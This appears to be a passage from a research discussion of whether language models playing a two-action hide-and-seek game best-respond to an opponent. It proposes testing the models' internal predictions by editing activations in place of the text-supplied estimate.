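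These models answered questions about fictional characters and had no moves to choose. The language-model players in the two-action version of hide-and-seek did choose moves, and they picked the best action far more often when researchers corrected their estimate of what the opponent expected. That result meets the best-response criterion, but the researchers edited an estimate that the model received as text. An equivalent test of the model's internal prediction would leave the text unchanged, edit the activations that represent the opponent's next move, and check whether the seeker switches to matching the new move and the hider switches to avoiding it.
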